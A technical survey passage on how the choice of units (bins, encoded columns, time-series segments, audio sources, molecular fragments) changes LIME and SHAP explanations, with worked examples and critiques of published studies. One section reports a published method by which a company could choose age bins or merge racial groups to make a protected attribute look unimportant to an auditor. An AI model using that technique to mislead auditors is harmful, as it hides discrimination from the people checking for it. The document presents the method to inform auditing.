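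An AI judge rated the citations on precision (the share of cited blocks with relevant information) and recall (whether the blocks together supported the statement). Wang and colleagues compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. Blocks of four or eight sentences did best in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text, and the smallest blocks did best in none. For Llama 3.3 70B and statements citing 8 to 15 sentences, the combined score rose from 0.37 with single sentences to 0.67 with blocks of eight.

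Part of this gain comes from the measure. A block counts as relevant if any sentence in it is, so high precision is easier to reach with large blocks. Recall does not have this bias, and for the two largest models it also rose as blocks grew to eight sentences, at least for statements citing 16 to 31 sentences. The comparison also involves different statements. A statement in the 8-to-15 range cites exactly one block of eight, but at least eight separate sentences when the units are single sentences. Llama cited that many separate sentences in this range for only 339 statements, perhaps because those claims were unusually hard to support.

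In a further test that avoids this second problem, Wang and colleagues chose the best block size for each type of task on half of the queries and applied it to the other half. The combined score was 16% to 30% higher than with single sentences. The best size depended on how the evidence was laid out. When Llama 3.3 70B cited 16 to 31 sentences, blocks of four sentences worked best for questions that connect facts from separate documents, and blocks of 16 worked best for summaries of government reports, where the evidence forms long continuous passages.

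## Bins, encoded categories and feature groups in tables

The columns of a table divide each row into named parts, but explainers often use different units. Ranges of values are often more natural than exact numbers. They also make averages easier to estimate, because few rows share exactly the same value in a column such as income. For this reason, *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) divides each numeric column into ten ranges with about the same number of rows in each.

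Before training a model, developers may also turn one column of categories into several columns of ones and zeros, because many models accept only numbers. They may also combine columns into quantities that people cannot easily interpret, such as a squared sum of a room's temperature and height (Sokol and Flach, 2020, *Explainability Fact Sheets*).

### How LIME explains a table row

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe how the default version of LIME samples numeric columns:

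1. Divide each column at its quartiles, so that each of the four bins holds about a quarter of the rows in a reference table.
2. To make a new sample, pick one of the four bins at random for each column, and draw a value from the clipped normal distribution for that bin.
3. Record a 1 for each column where the chosen bin is the one that the explained row falls into, and a 0 for every other column.

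LIME draws 5,000 samples by default and fits its surrogate to them as usual. Each unit is "in the same bin as this row", and random values from the other bins represent its absence. Each value is plausible by itself, unlike a black patch in a photograph. But LIME draws every column independently, so it can produce an 18-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

A sample's weight is $e^{-k/2\nu^2}$, where $k$ is the number of columns in which its bin differs from the row's and $\nu$ is the kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as $\sqrt{0.75d}$ for $d$ columns. A sample that differs in every column then still has a weight of 0.51, compared with 1 for a sample that matches in all of them. With such similar weights, the score of column $j$ is close to its limit for a very wide kernel:

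$$\beta_j=\frac{p}{p-1}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid b_j=b_j^\star]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)]\bigr)$$

Here $p$ is the number of bins, $b_j$ is the sample's bin in column $j$ and $b_j^\star$ is the explained row's bin in that column. Because LIME samples each bin equally often, this is the model's average output when the column's value lies in the explained row's bin, minus its average output when the value lies in any other bin.

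Not all software follows this procedure. Garreau and von Luxburg mention the R package localModel, which chooses new bins for each explained row, and the package iml, which does not use bins.

### Sudden changes at the edge of a bin

The formula depends on the row's bins but not on its exact values. Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that two rows that fall in the same bin in every column get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. They confirm this with a model trained on wine data.

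Suppose a credit model adds one point for each year of an applicant's age. Age is divided into four bins at 30, 42 and 55, and the average ages in the bins are 25, 36, 48 and 66.

| Applicant's age | Average age in own bin | Average of the other three bins | Score for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 36 | 46.3 | −10.3 |
| 41 | 36 | 46.3 | −10.3 |
| 43 | 48 | 42.3 | +5.7 |

The first two applicants get the same score although they are ten years apart, while the last two, only two years apart, get scores with opposite signs. Someone comparing the explanations would think that age counted against the 41-year-old and in favour of the 43-year-old, although the model gives them almost the same number of points for age. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that such jumps could explain why other researchers found LIME unstable.

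More bins make each range narrower, but they can reduce a column's score to zero. For example, suppose a column's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, a linear model multiplies the column by 1, and the explained row has a value of 1.

| Number of bins | Row's own bin | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 10 | 10.0 |
| 3 | −3.3 to 3.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 to 5 | 3.3 |
| 5 | −2 to 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 to 3.3 | 2.0 |

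With an odd number of bins, the row falls in the middle one, and the bins on either side cancel out. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same effect in a linear model with ten columns. Changing from four bins to five moved all ten scores close to zero. They object that the choice of bins should not remove a column that the model uses. A small score is reasonable for a value near the average. In this example, the Shapley value is 1 if the columns are independent, so four bins overstate the column's contribution and five make it look close to zero.

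Changing the kernel width does not affect the scores of a linear model, but it reversed the sign of one column's score for a nonlinear model of the wine data.

### False signals from tree models

A decision tree divides the table into rectangular regions and gives the same output everywhere within a region. LIME can give a column a high score even where changing that column has no effect on the tree's output.

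Suppose a decision tree outputs 1 for people aged 30 to 42 whose income is in the top quarter, and 0 for everyone else. The row being explained is a 35-year-old with an income in the bottom quarter, for whom the output would be 0 at any age. But LIME also varies income. When age stays in the 30-to-42 bin, a quarter of the samples have a top-quarter income and get an output of 1. At other ages, all samples get 0. With a wide kernel, LIME therefore gives age a score of 0.25, the same as it would for a 35-year-old with a top-quarter income.

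The score for income is 0 − 1/12, or about −0.08, so LIME ranks age as more important than the low income that rules this person out. The Shapley values over the same bins are 0.09 for age and −0.16 for income. Age gets a positive value here too because Shapley values also average over different incomes, but income ranks first.

Garreau and von Luxburg showed this problem using a tree trained on a function with a single bump. Two points in a flat part of the function, far from the bump, still had a high score for the first column because they fell in the same bin of that column as the bump. Garreau and von Luxburg expect such false signals to be less visible in tables with many columns, where rows line up with a distant region less often. They also suggest weighting samples by their actual values instead of only counting the bins that differ.

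### All other bins count as one

Sokol and Flach point out that the surrogate treats all bins other than the row's own as the same, even if the original bins separated the model's different predictions well.

Suppose a model's approval probability depends only on age. It is 0.1 under 30, 0.5 from 30 to 44, and 0.7 both from 45 to 59 and from 60 upwards. For a 35-year-old, the surrogate has one unit, "aged 30 to 44". Its score is 0.5 minus the average output of the samples outside that range, so it depends on the share of those samples that are under 30.

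| Source of the samples | Share of outside samples under 30 | Average output outside | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME with four bins | 33% | 0.50 | 0 |
| LIME with the two oldest bins merged | 50% | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| A mostly young group of applicants | 60% | 0.34 | +0.16 |
| A mostly older group of applicants | 20% | 0.58 | −0.08 |

The model, the applicant and the applicant's own bin are the same in every row. With four bins, age scores zero even though it is the only feature the model uses. Merging the two oldest bins changes the score, although the model treats both bins identically, because LIME samples each bin equally often and so draws fewer old applicants after the merge.

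Sokol and Flach derive this dependence on sample counts for two columns and a surrogate without an intercept (a constant starting value). Let $w_{11}$ be the number of samples in the row's bin for both columns, $w_{10}$ the number in its bin for the first column only, and $w_{01}$ the number in its bin for the second only. Let $\bar y_1$ be the average output of all samples in the row's bin for the first column, and $\bar y_2$ the same for the second. The scores $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ then satisfy

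$$\theta_1+\frac{w_{11}}{w_{11}+w_{10}}\,\theta_2=\bar y_1,\qquad \frac{w_{11}}{w_{11}+w_{01}}\,\theta_1+\theta_2=\bar y_2$$

Two very different sets of bins produce identical scores if these fractions and averages match, so someone could manipulate an explanation by choosing how many samples to place in each cell.

Sokol and Flach also conclude that samples outside both of the row's bins affect only the intercept, and that more than three bins per column bring no benefit. But outside samples leave the score unchanged only if the surrogate has no intercept. In the age example, a surrogate without one would give a score of 0.5 in every row of the table. LIME fits an intercept, so the outside samples and the edges of distant bins both affect the score.

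To reduce randomness, Sokol and Flach recommend sampling rows with their original values and then sorting them into bins. This avoids turning a 0 back into a number, but the mix of samples depends on the sampling method, as in the last two rows of the table.

### Bins from decision trees

Quartiles depend only on how the data are distributed. Sokol and Flach prefer bins that separate different predictions, ideally made for the neighbourhood of the row being explained. They say that using one set of bins for every row is like reusing one photograph's superpixels on unrelated pictures.

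A decision tree can find such bins because it splits the data to keep similar outcomes together. Sokol and Flach compared trees with quartile bins on four public data sets. For the two with numeric outcomes, they measured how much the outcomes vary within each cell (one combination of bins), then averaged this over all cells, weighting each cell by its number of rows.

On the Boston housing data, the quartile bins produced 441 occupied cells, but a tree with only 80 cells had more uniform prices within its cells. On the diabetes data, a tree needed 224 cells to do better than 428 quartile cells. Trees also needed far fewer cells when Sokol and Flach built them around individual rows.

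However, the housing data contain only 506 homes, so most of the 441 quartile cells hold a single home and are therefore perfectly uniform. Matching that uniformity with 80 cells is a real reduction. The diabetes data contain 442 patients, so 224 cells leave about two patients in each, and the tree may largely have memorised them. Sokol and Flach also fitted and scored the trees on the same outcomes. They used the true outcomes rather than a model's predictions, so the experiment doesn't directly test how well tree bins explain a black box.

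Tree cells can also be harder to present, because one cell may combine conditions on several columns, such as "under 30 with an income above 50,000", and its score then doesn't belong to a single column. Sokol and Flach suggest using the tree itself as the surrogate, so that a reader can follow its rules.

### When binning changes the model

*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) examines how bins affect the importance of age and race. They used XGBoost classifiers, which combine many decision trees, and 2018 census data from Virginia to predict whether 46,144 people earned more than $50,000 and whether 25,524 people had public health insurance.

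In one set of experiments, a column was binned and a new model was trained on the result. On the income task, the average importance of age rose with the number of bins. With five or ten bins, age's rank for some individuals differed by as many as 20 places from its rank in a model trained on exact ages. Where age had ranked first before binning, it often fell by three to five places. The income data have only eight columns, so a 20-place shift is possible only if the ranking counts each encoded category separately.

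They trained models in which race was encoded as one group versus everyone else. The average importance of race was lower in each of these models than when race was encoded as four separate groups.

The explanations may still be correct despite these results. A model that receives only "under 50" cannot use age to distinguish a 25-year-old from a 45-year-old, so age may really affect its predictions less.

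### Hiding age and race from an auditor

In their other experiments, Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the data given to the explainer. For one person in the income data, age ranked first with a score of 0.99. They then divided the age range into 12 equal-width bins and replaced each age with the median age in its bin. The score fell to 0.37, and age dropped to fifth place.

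They describe how a company could use this to mislead an auditor. The company's model relies on a protected characteristic, such as age. The auditor can run the model and compute SHAP values, but receives only data the company has already processed, so the company can choose bins that make age look unimportant.

To find such bins, Hwang and colleagues used an optimisation method that tried 300 sets of boundaries between ages 17 and 94. It searched for boundaries that ranked age as low as possible while keeping fidelity at least as high as with equal-width bins. Fidelity is their term for the share of people for whom the scores still add up to the model's original decision. The search made age look less important than exact ages did, and usually less important than equal-width bins did. Its advantage shrank as the number of bins grew, because good boundaries became harder to find.

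They could not search for boundaries between races, so they tried merging groups.

| Change to the data | Fidelity, income | Fidelity, insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Age in 2 bins | 88.6% | 94.4% |
| Age in 4 bins | 92.4% | 97.0% |
| Age in 7 bins | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| White / Black, Asian and other | 98.6% | 99.6% |
| White and Black / Asian and other | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| White and Asian / Black and other | 99.2% | 99.7% |

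Two ways of dividing people into three racial groups each had a fidelity of at least 99.6% on both tasks. Merging White and Black people into one group made race look much less important on both tasks, and almost irrelevant on the insurance task. Hwang and colleagues suspect that being White is a strong signal for the model, and that merging the groups dilutes it.

The high fidelity is less reassuring than it looks because it measures only which side of the threshold the scores add up to. An approval probability could fall from 0.9 to 0.51 and still count as faithful. If the model is fixed, then in the roughly 2% of cases that mismatch after merging White and Black people, changing only the recorded race reversed the decision. An auditor looking for discrimination would most want to find these people.

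The paper is also inconsistent about whether the model in these experiments was trained on the original data, as in its description of the set-up, or on the binned data, as in its formal definition of the attack. If Hwang and colleagues followed the formal definition, part of the fall in importance could come from a change in the model. The example of the person whose age fell to fifth place does not have this problem, because Hwang and colleagues state that the model stayed fixed.

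### Is it still the same function?

One could object that SHAP explains a different function when it receives binned ages, even if the model is fixed. Hwang and colleagues illustrate their argument with four imaginary loan applicants, aged 30, 40, 50 and 40. If the model subtracts one point from anyone under 35 and otherwise ignores age, the average effect is −0.25, so the Shapley value of age for Ann, the 30-year-old, is −1 − (−0.25) = −0.75.

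Suppose we now replace each age with the median of its bin, "under 50" or "50 and above". Ann's age becomes 40. The model no longer subtracts a point from anyone, and SHAP gives age a score of zero for all four applicants. If $m$ replaces each age with its bin's median, SHAP has correctly explained $f(m(x))$ instead of $f(x)$.

Amoukou and colleagues make the objection more precise by proving that a smooth, reversible change to a column leaves its Shapley value the same if the model is adjusted to match. Recording age in months instead of years would therefore make no difference. The theorem does not cover binning, which is not reversible, because nobody can recover Ann's age from "under 50".

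The objection is correct, so these experiments do not test a different partition. Age is one unit in both explanations, but the model receives a different value when that unit is present. The auditor has only the altered data and may still believe that the explanation describes the real decisions. Comparing the model's outputs on the supplied data with the decisions applicants received would reveal some of the changes, and comparing them with the original probabilities would reveal more. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits also examine how a company prepared its data.

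### One category in several columns

One-hot encoding replaces a column of categories with one column for each category. A smoker has a 1 under "smoker: yes" and a 0 under "smoker: no". Hwang and colleagues note that an explanation may give a high score to both columns, which record the same fact, or to only one of them. For a racially biased lending model, "White: 1" and "Black: 0" could both appear as reasons for approving the same applicant.

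A common remedy is to add the scores of the encoded columns, as Hwang and colleagues do for race. But the sum does not generally equal the score the original column would have.

Suppose a tree outputs 1, meaning high risk, if a person is over 60, "smoker: yes" is 1 and "smoker: no" is 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. An explainer is applied to the prediction for a 70-year-old smoker, and it replaces the columns it switches off with values from a 40-year-old non-smoker. All three columns are needed for the prediction, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

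| Units | Age | Smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Three columns, with the smoking scores added | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Age and one smoking unit | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Adding the scores makes smoking look twice as important as age, just because it has two columns. If the tree had checked only "smoker: yes", the sum would have been correct. The two trees give the same output for every real person, so the error depends on which of the redundant columns the model uses. The three-column version also requires outputs for impossible people, such as someone who is neither a smoker nor a non-smoker.

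Amoukou and colleagues prove that treating all the encoded columns as one unit gives the original column's Shapley value and the correct scores for the other columns. In a simulation with one categorical and three numeric columns, summing the encoded columns' separate scores often gave a total with the opposite sign from the correct score. The errors were much larger with dummy encoding, which leaves out one of the categories, than with one-hot encoding.

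The mistake also affects real data. Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021), in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, trained a random forest on four categorical columns from US census data and explained 5,000 predictions. Adding the encoded scores, instead of treating each original column as one unit, changed the ranking of the columns in 10% of cases. For example, education looked important for a married local government worker who had left school by the fourth grade, but only when they added the scores.

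*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls adding the scores "a common misconception" and recommends the Owen value. With age in one group and both smoking columns in another, age scores 1/2 and the smoking columns score 1/4 each. The two smoking scores add up to the correct 1/2, and each category still has its own score.

Merging the columns raises the score for age from 1/3 to 1/2. *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (2023) treats such changes as a flaw in applying Shapley values to merged columns, because the influence of the other columns has not changed. This objection is weak for encoded categories, because the table originally had one smoking column, whose score is a natural reference. It is stronger for columns that were always separate, such as income and savings.

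### Groups of related columns

Grouping columns can help when many of them measure similar things. Ten columns that describe a person's wealth may each rank below age even if together they matter more. Grouping can also make the explainer's samples more realistic. If it replaces all ten columns with values from the same person, it won't combine a large fortune with no savings.

Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping columns by meaning or by statistical dependence. For house prices, groups by meaning could include the building, its location and its luxury features. A clustering algorithm can form groups by dependence, putting strongly correlated columns together. Grouping also reduces computation, since dividing 50 columns into five groups cuts the number of terms in the Shapley formula by a factor of more than $10^{13}$.

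In one test of grouping features by meaning, a random forest predicted whether a customer had made a claim, using 10,302 car insurance records with 23 columns. The three feature groups were personal information, driving record and car. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three earlier claims, personal information lowered the predicted risk, while the driving record and, to a lesser extent, the car raised it.

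Another customer was a single mother of four who drove 27 miles to work and had two children who also drove. The personal information group raised her predicted risk the most. Jullum and colleagues find this unsurprising, given her commute and the young drivers. But the same group contains gender, marital status and single parenthood, and its score doesn't show which columns mattered. Grouping could therefore hide discrimination even if nobody intended it. Making gender a separate unit would be a simple check.

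Jullum and colleagues also suggest grouping engineered columns by the source they came from. This works if each column has only one source. The squared sum of temperature and room height has two sources, so it doesn't fit into a partition with one group per source.

An explainer can avoid this problem by using the original columns as units and repeating the data preparation for every sample. Switching off the temperature then changes the squared sum but not the height. Switching off a person's smoking status changes both encoded columns together, so no sample describes an impossible person. This requires the original data and the code that prepares them, which the auditor in Hwang and colleagues' scenario does not have.

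## Segments of time series and parts of graphs

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as the voltage of a heartbeat, and has no ready-made parts like the words of a text or the columns of a table. A single reading of 0.4 millivolts could be on the way up to a peak or on the way down, so its score would tell a doctor very little. Doctors look at longer pieces, such as the QRS complex, the sharp spike that appears when the heart's main chambers contract.

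A graph, which consists of nodes joined by edges, can be divided into units in even more ways. In a molecule, for example, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds, so the units could be single atoms, single bonds or any connected group of atoms.

### How LIMESegment divides a series

The simplest cut uses windows of equal length, but a border may then run through the middle of a heartbeat. Change-point methods instead place borders where the signal starts to behave differently. Sivill and Flach (2022), in *LIMESegment*, use this idea to adapt LIME to time series. Lecture slides from the University of Würzburg set out the procedure:

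1. Slide a window of fixed length along the series and compute the correlation between every pair of windows. Link each window to its closest match, and join neighbouring windows if the closest match is the next one.
2. Compare the ratio of mean to standard deviation in neighbouring windows. Join each window to the neighbour with the more similar ratio, and stop at the number of segments the user asked for.
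3. Switch segments off at random. Find a frequency that persists throughout the series and put this background signal in place of the missing segments.
4. Weight each sample by its dynamic time warping distance from the original. This distance lines up similar shapes before comparing them, so a peak that comes slightly late counts as a small change.
5. Fit LIME's usual linear surrogate.

Step 2 is needed because correlation ignores the level of a signal. The windows (1, 2, 3) and (101, 102, 103) have a perfect correlation of 1, but their ratios are 2 and 102.

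*TS-MULE* (Schlegel, Vo and colleagues, 2021) offers several other ways to segment a series for forecasting models. One, based on a method called SAX, divides the range of values into bins and starts a new segment whenever the series moves into another bin. With two bins, one for low values and one for high, the series 1, 1, 2, 8, 9, 2 has three segments: (1, 1, 2), (8, 9) and (2). Another starts a new segment where the series suddenly stops resembling other parts of itself.

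Schlegel and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring time points with zeros and compared the damage to the forecast with the damage from changing random points. Equal-length windows worked well for air-quality inputs of 24 points. Segments based on similarity did better on traffic inputs of 72 points, where zeroing the highest-scoring points did 3.4 times as much damage as changing random ones for a convolutional network and 9.3 times as much for a recurrent one. For a third network the ratio was only 0.18, worse than random. That network's forecasts were also much less accurate than the other two networks', so there may have been little to explain.

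### Equal windows against specialised segments

The broadest comparison, *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025), tests eight ways of dividing a time series into segments. It covers four classifiers and five datasets, including hand gestures, eye movements and the brightness of stars. For most combinations of classifier and dataset, the segmentation made almost no difference to the quality of the explanation. Papadeas and colleagues therefore recommend equal windows, which require no extra computation.

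They explain this result by noting that the specialised methods produced segments of nearly equal length on most of the datasets. The experiment therefore shows that small shifts in the borders matter little, but it provides less evidence about cuts that differ greatly.

On the star data, the best segmentation method depended on which values replaced the missing ones. Three of the methods produced a mixture of very long and very short segments. With a ResNet classifier, these three did worse than the others when the test replaced time points with random noise and SHAP replaced missing segments with zeros. They did better when the test used the overall mean, especially if SHAP used the average training series.

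The paper's abstract and conclusion also state that the number of segments matters more than the segmentation method. The reported results do not support this, because they compare methods, fills and classifiers without varying the number of segments.

Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024) provide better evidence on granularity in *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series*. They kept each trained classifier fixed and computed SHAP values for single time points, then for equal chunks. Their artificial data had eight channels of 500 points each, and the correct class depended on 100 consecutive points in two of the channels. They cut each channel into 5, 10, 15 or 20 chunks and averaged the results. The table shows how well the highest scores matched the points that mattered, on a scale where a random ranking gets 0.052 and a perfect one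 gets 1.

| Classifier | Single points | Chunks |
|---|---|---|
| ConvTran | 0.194 | 0.457 |
| MiniRocket | 0.088 | 0.477 |
| ResNet | 0.175 | 0.544 |
| dResNet | 0.131 | 0.584 |

Using chunks instead of single points reduced the number of units from 4,000 to between 40 and 160, and the computing time for MiniRocket from 17 hours to 20 minutes. But the points that mattered formed blocks, which favours block-shaped units. On recordings of jumps and weightlifting, where the correct answer is unknown, single points scored higher than chunks in five of eight comparisons. The chunk scores are averages over four chunk counts, so they don't show which count worked best. Chunks that spanned all channels gave poor results, so each channel needed its own units.

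### Scores for segments of unequal length

Tests that hide time points one by one require a score for every point. Usually, each point gets the score of its whole segment. Papadeas and colleagues instead divide the segment's score by its length, so that the points' scores add up to the segment's Shapley value.

If a segment of 50 points scores 0.5 and another of 10 points scores 0.2, the long segment ranks first as a whole, but its points get 0.01 each while those of the short one get 0.02. Dividing each segment's score by its number of points improved the test results for most datasets, especially those with segments of very uneven length. Part of the gain comes from the test, which hides a fixed number of points at each step and so favors ranking by effect per point. Finding out which segment matters most still requires the undivided scores.

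### Segments that follow known patterns

*ShapeX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses segments that follow shapelets, short patterns that help to tell the classes apart. A separate network learns the shapelets from training data. ShapeX then marks the segments of a new series that resemble each shapelet and computes their Shapley values. To leave a segment out, it draws a straight line between the segment's two ends, which avoids sudden jumps. When Huang and colleagues used equal windows instead, the explanations were clearly worse on both of the real datasets they tried.

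This need not contradict Papadeas and colleagues, whose specialised methods look for changes in the signal, whether or not they help separate the classes. However, ShapeX learns its shapelets from the correct labels, not from the predictions of the model it explains. If the model relies on a shortcut that the shapelets miss, there may be no unit that covers it. The number and length of the shapelets also need tuning for each dataset.

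*CoLaX* (2026) uses the same kind of scoring but shows only the size of each segment's effect, so a reader cannot tell whether a segment counted for or against the prediction.

### Events in a business process

Some sequences consist of events, such as the steps of a loan application. In *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring*, Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues (2026) explained the same recurrent network with single events and with two kinds of segment. Their own method places segment borders at unusual transitions between events. Each transition inside a segment adds a penalty of $-\log p$, where $p$ is how often the second event follows the first in the records. A border replaces that penalty with a fixed penalty $\beta$, so the method cuts where $p<e^{-\beta}$. With $\beta=2$, it cuts where the second event follows the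 first less than about 13.5% of the time.

Sahatova and colleagues then replaced either the most important events, covering 40% of the sequence, or the rest. Replacing the important events should change the prediction a lot, and replacing the rest should change it only a little. The table gives the average change for loan applications, relative to the original output.

| Units | Cancellation: important part | Cancellation: rest | Acceptance: important part | Acceptance: rest |
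|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single events | 0.832 | 0.005 | 0.909 | 0.525 |
| Segments from an earlier method | 0.773 | 0.005 | 1.352 | 0.329 |
| Segments cut at unusual steps | 0.769 | 0.008 | 1.278 | 0.233 |

Sahatova and colleagues conclude that single events are slightly more faithful to the model and that segments are easier to understand. Their results support the claim about faithfulness for predicted cancellations. For predicted acceptances, both kinds of segment did better than single events on both measures, although these figures vary widely between cases because the original outputs are close to zero.

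The segments made it easy to see that repeated loan offers pushed the prediction towards cancellation. A second set of records, from a Dutch municipality, had 283 kinds of event, and most steps were rare. There, the method cut 30 events into about 13 segments, which is hardly coarser than scoring each event.

### Frequency bands

Time segments are a poor choice for a cue that lasts throughout the recording. If a model detects a worn bearing by its steady high-pitched whine, hiding one segment leaves the whine audible in all the others. Hiding a unit that covers a range of frequencies can remove the whine completely. Such units work poorly for a single click, which is short but spread over many frequencies.

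*FreqRISE* (2024) hides random parts of a signal in time, frequency or both, as the user chooses, and scores them as RISE does for images. *FLEXtime* (2024) uses a bank of filters that each let through one frequency band. *C-SHAP for time series* (2025) splits a series into components meant to make sense to people and computes SHAP values for them. It uses this method for recognising movements and predicting how long a machine will last.

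### Sound as blocks or as instruments

A spectrogram is a picture of sound, with time on one axis, frequency on the other and loudness shown by brightness. SLIME, an adaptation of LIME to music, cuts this picture into rectangles. The later *audioLIME* (Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer, 2020) argues that rectangles suit sound badly for two reasons. Sounds overlap without hiding one another, so a rectangle can contain both a voice and a guitar. A single sound can also occupy several separate places, as a sung note does with its overtones.

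AudioLIME takes its units from a program that separates a recording into sources such as voice, drums, bass and piano. It can also cut each source into time segments, so four sources with three segments each give 12 units. Switching a unit off means leaving it out of the mix. This is more natural than greying out a patch of a photograph, because a song without its drums, for example, is still music. A listener can play the highest-scoring units.

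Haunschmid and colleagues tested two models that assign tags such as "rock" or "electronic", using 100 songs. They gave each model only the top few units and checked whether it produced the same tag. The tags matched more often with audioLIME's units than with SLIME's rectangles or randomly chosen sources. However, a separated voice may contain far more of the music than one rectangle, so the same number of units may not contain the same amount of sound.

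In one song tagged "female vocalist", the top three units all contained a woman's singing. However, as *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020) acknowledges, the score does not show whether the model responds to the pitch, the timbre or something else about the voice. The units also depend on the separation program, which recognises only a few types of source and can add artefacts. *LMAC-TD* (2024) builds source separation into the explainer and generates the audible explanation from the classifier's internal representations.

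### Atoms, bonds and functional groups

Chemists usually reason about functional groups rather than single atoms. These are small sets of atoms with typical effects, such as the hydroxyl group (one oxygen and one hydrogen), which helps a molecule dissolve in water. Many explainers for graphs ignore these groups. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer can highlight bonds that do not form a connected piece. SubgraphX finds connected pieces but may separate the nitrogen of a nitro group from its two oxygens.

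Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Chemistry-intuitive explanation of graph neural networks for molecular property prediction*, restrict the units to pieces that chemists recognise. Their method, SME, uses functional groups, fragments that chemists could join in a laboratory (BRICS), and the molecule's ring systems and side chains (Murcko). It gives each unit a leave-one-out score.

The models are graph neural networks, which describe each atom by a list of numbers, repeatedly update each list using those of neighbouring atoms, and then combine all the lists into one prediction. *Variational Quantum Attention for Molecular Graph Learning* (2026) explains that SME masks a unit only at this last step, so the molecule stays intact. But the neighbours' lists already contain information about the masked atoms, so the score may miss part of the unit's effect.

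For one molecule, the solubility model gave a methyl group (one carbon with three hydrogens) a score of −0.53, meaning it made the molecule less soluble. Isopropyl, with three carbons, had a stronger effect, and cyclohexyl, with six, had the strongest. This trend is harder to see in the scores of individual atoms, although part of the trend reflects the size of the units.

Wu and colleagues then replaced the methyl group with 17 others and ran the model again. Of the 14 groups with a higher average score than methyl across the dataset, 13 raised the predicted solubility. The rank correlation between average scores and new predictions was 0.88. This is good evidence that the scores describe the model, though it comes from one molecule.

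The method worked less well on a model that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations. One molecule contained three toxic groups, and its amino group scored only 0.003 because the remaining groups were enough for the model to predict toxicity. In two other molecules, the highest score went to a harmless-looking ring. The known toxic groups there count as toxic only when attached to such a ring, so masking the ring meant that none of them counted. Scoring combinations of fragments identified the toxic groups in every molecule Wu and colleagues tested.

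Chemical units also exposed a fault in the model, which treated isocyanate groups as protective although they are known to be toxic. Only nine training molecules contained one, and seven of those were labelled non-toxic. A chemist could spot this error because the unit had a name. Wu and colleagues admit that restricting explanations to chemical units can also hide chemically meaningless patterns that a model has learned from flaws in the data.

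### Why removing an atom can leave an impossible molecule

Deleting an atom from a molecule may leave a structure that isn't a valid molecule. Ethanol, for example, has two carbons in a row followed by a hydroxyl group. Removing the middle carbon splits it into two pieces, each with a missing bond. Part of any change in the model's output may then be due to the broken structure, as can happen when deleting a word makes a sentence ungrammatical.

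A common alternative keeps the atom in place and sets the numbers that describe it to zero. But the bonds remain, so the model can still use the shape of the hidden part. *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking* (Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured this leak with pairs of molecules that share a part but differ greatly in predicted solubility. If a method perfectly hid everything outside the shared part, the two predictions would be equal.

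They compared zeroing the hidden part to swapping in realistic fragments and averaging the predictions. The fragments in the table come from CReM, a tool that uses only pieces found next to the same atoms in known molecules.

| How the hidden part joins the common part | Difference without hiding | After zeroing | After replacement | Pairs where replacement worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At one point | 2.81 | 2.08 | 1.68 | 88% |
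| At several points | 2.52 | 1.60 | 1.32 | 53% |

Replacement hid more of the original difference than zeroing did, but more than half of it remained in both rows. The comparison also favours replacement somewhat, because its averages leave out the pairs for which CReM found no valid molecule, and these may be the harder ones.

Realistic replacement also limits the choice of units. CReM cannot exchange part of a ring, so if an explainer marks one ring atom as important, the whole ring must be replaced.

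## What would make one set of units better than another

Most inputs allow several sensible divisions, and a different division can put a different part first. This suggests that no part of an input is simply the most important one. The argument has four steps:

1. A score belongs to a unit, so there are no scores until someone chooses the units.
2. For most inputs, more than one choice is defensible.
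3. Two defensible choices can rank the same content differently.
4. A ranking therefore describes a model together with a choice of units, and not the model alone.

Scores need units by definition, because the Shapley formula sums over sets of units and LIME's regression has one coefficient for each unit. Rankings can differ with the choice of units, as in the earlier example, where object B ranks above region A when B is whole but below A when a border cuts B in half. The ranking also reverses without joint effects if each half of B adds 0.45 on its own.

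The purpose of an explanation narrows the choice of units but often leaves several defensible options. For example, "Which part of the picture made the model answer 'gorilla'?" could be about the animal, its face or a patch of fur. The claim that several choices are defensible is the most open to doubt. Someone could fairly object that each question has its own correct units, as in the choice between "not good" and a separate "not".

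Once an explainer has fixed the units, the removal rule and the scoring method, the exact scores are facts about the model that anyone can recompute, so the argument does not make them arbitrary.

### Facts that hold for any choice of units

Some facts about a model do not depend on how an explainer divides the picture. For example, if covering all of region B with black lowers the output by 0.9, that remains true under any partition. LIME's mean-colour rule is an exception, because the fill colour depends on where the borders between units fall. Similarly, if a region never changes the output, whatever else is visible, it scores zero as a unit however the rest of the picture is divided.

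Limited comparisons between models also remain possible. If two classifiers receive the same photograph with the same superpixels and replacements, a difference in their scores for the snow comes from the classifiers. The size of that difference might still change with a different set of superpixels.

These facts do not give a ranking that is independent of the choice of units. A picture contains an enormous number of possible regions, and someone has to decide which ones to compare. A Shapley or Banzhaf value averages the effects of adding a region to different sets of other regions, and the partition determines which effects are averaged.

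### Using the model's own inputs

One way to avoid choosing units is to score exactly what the model receives, such as pixels, tokens or columns. This is useful for audits because nobody can then choose bins that make age look unimportant.

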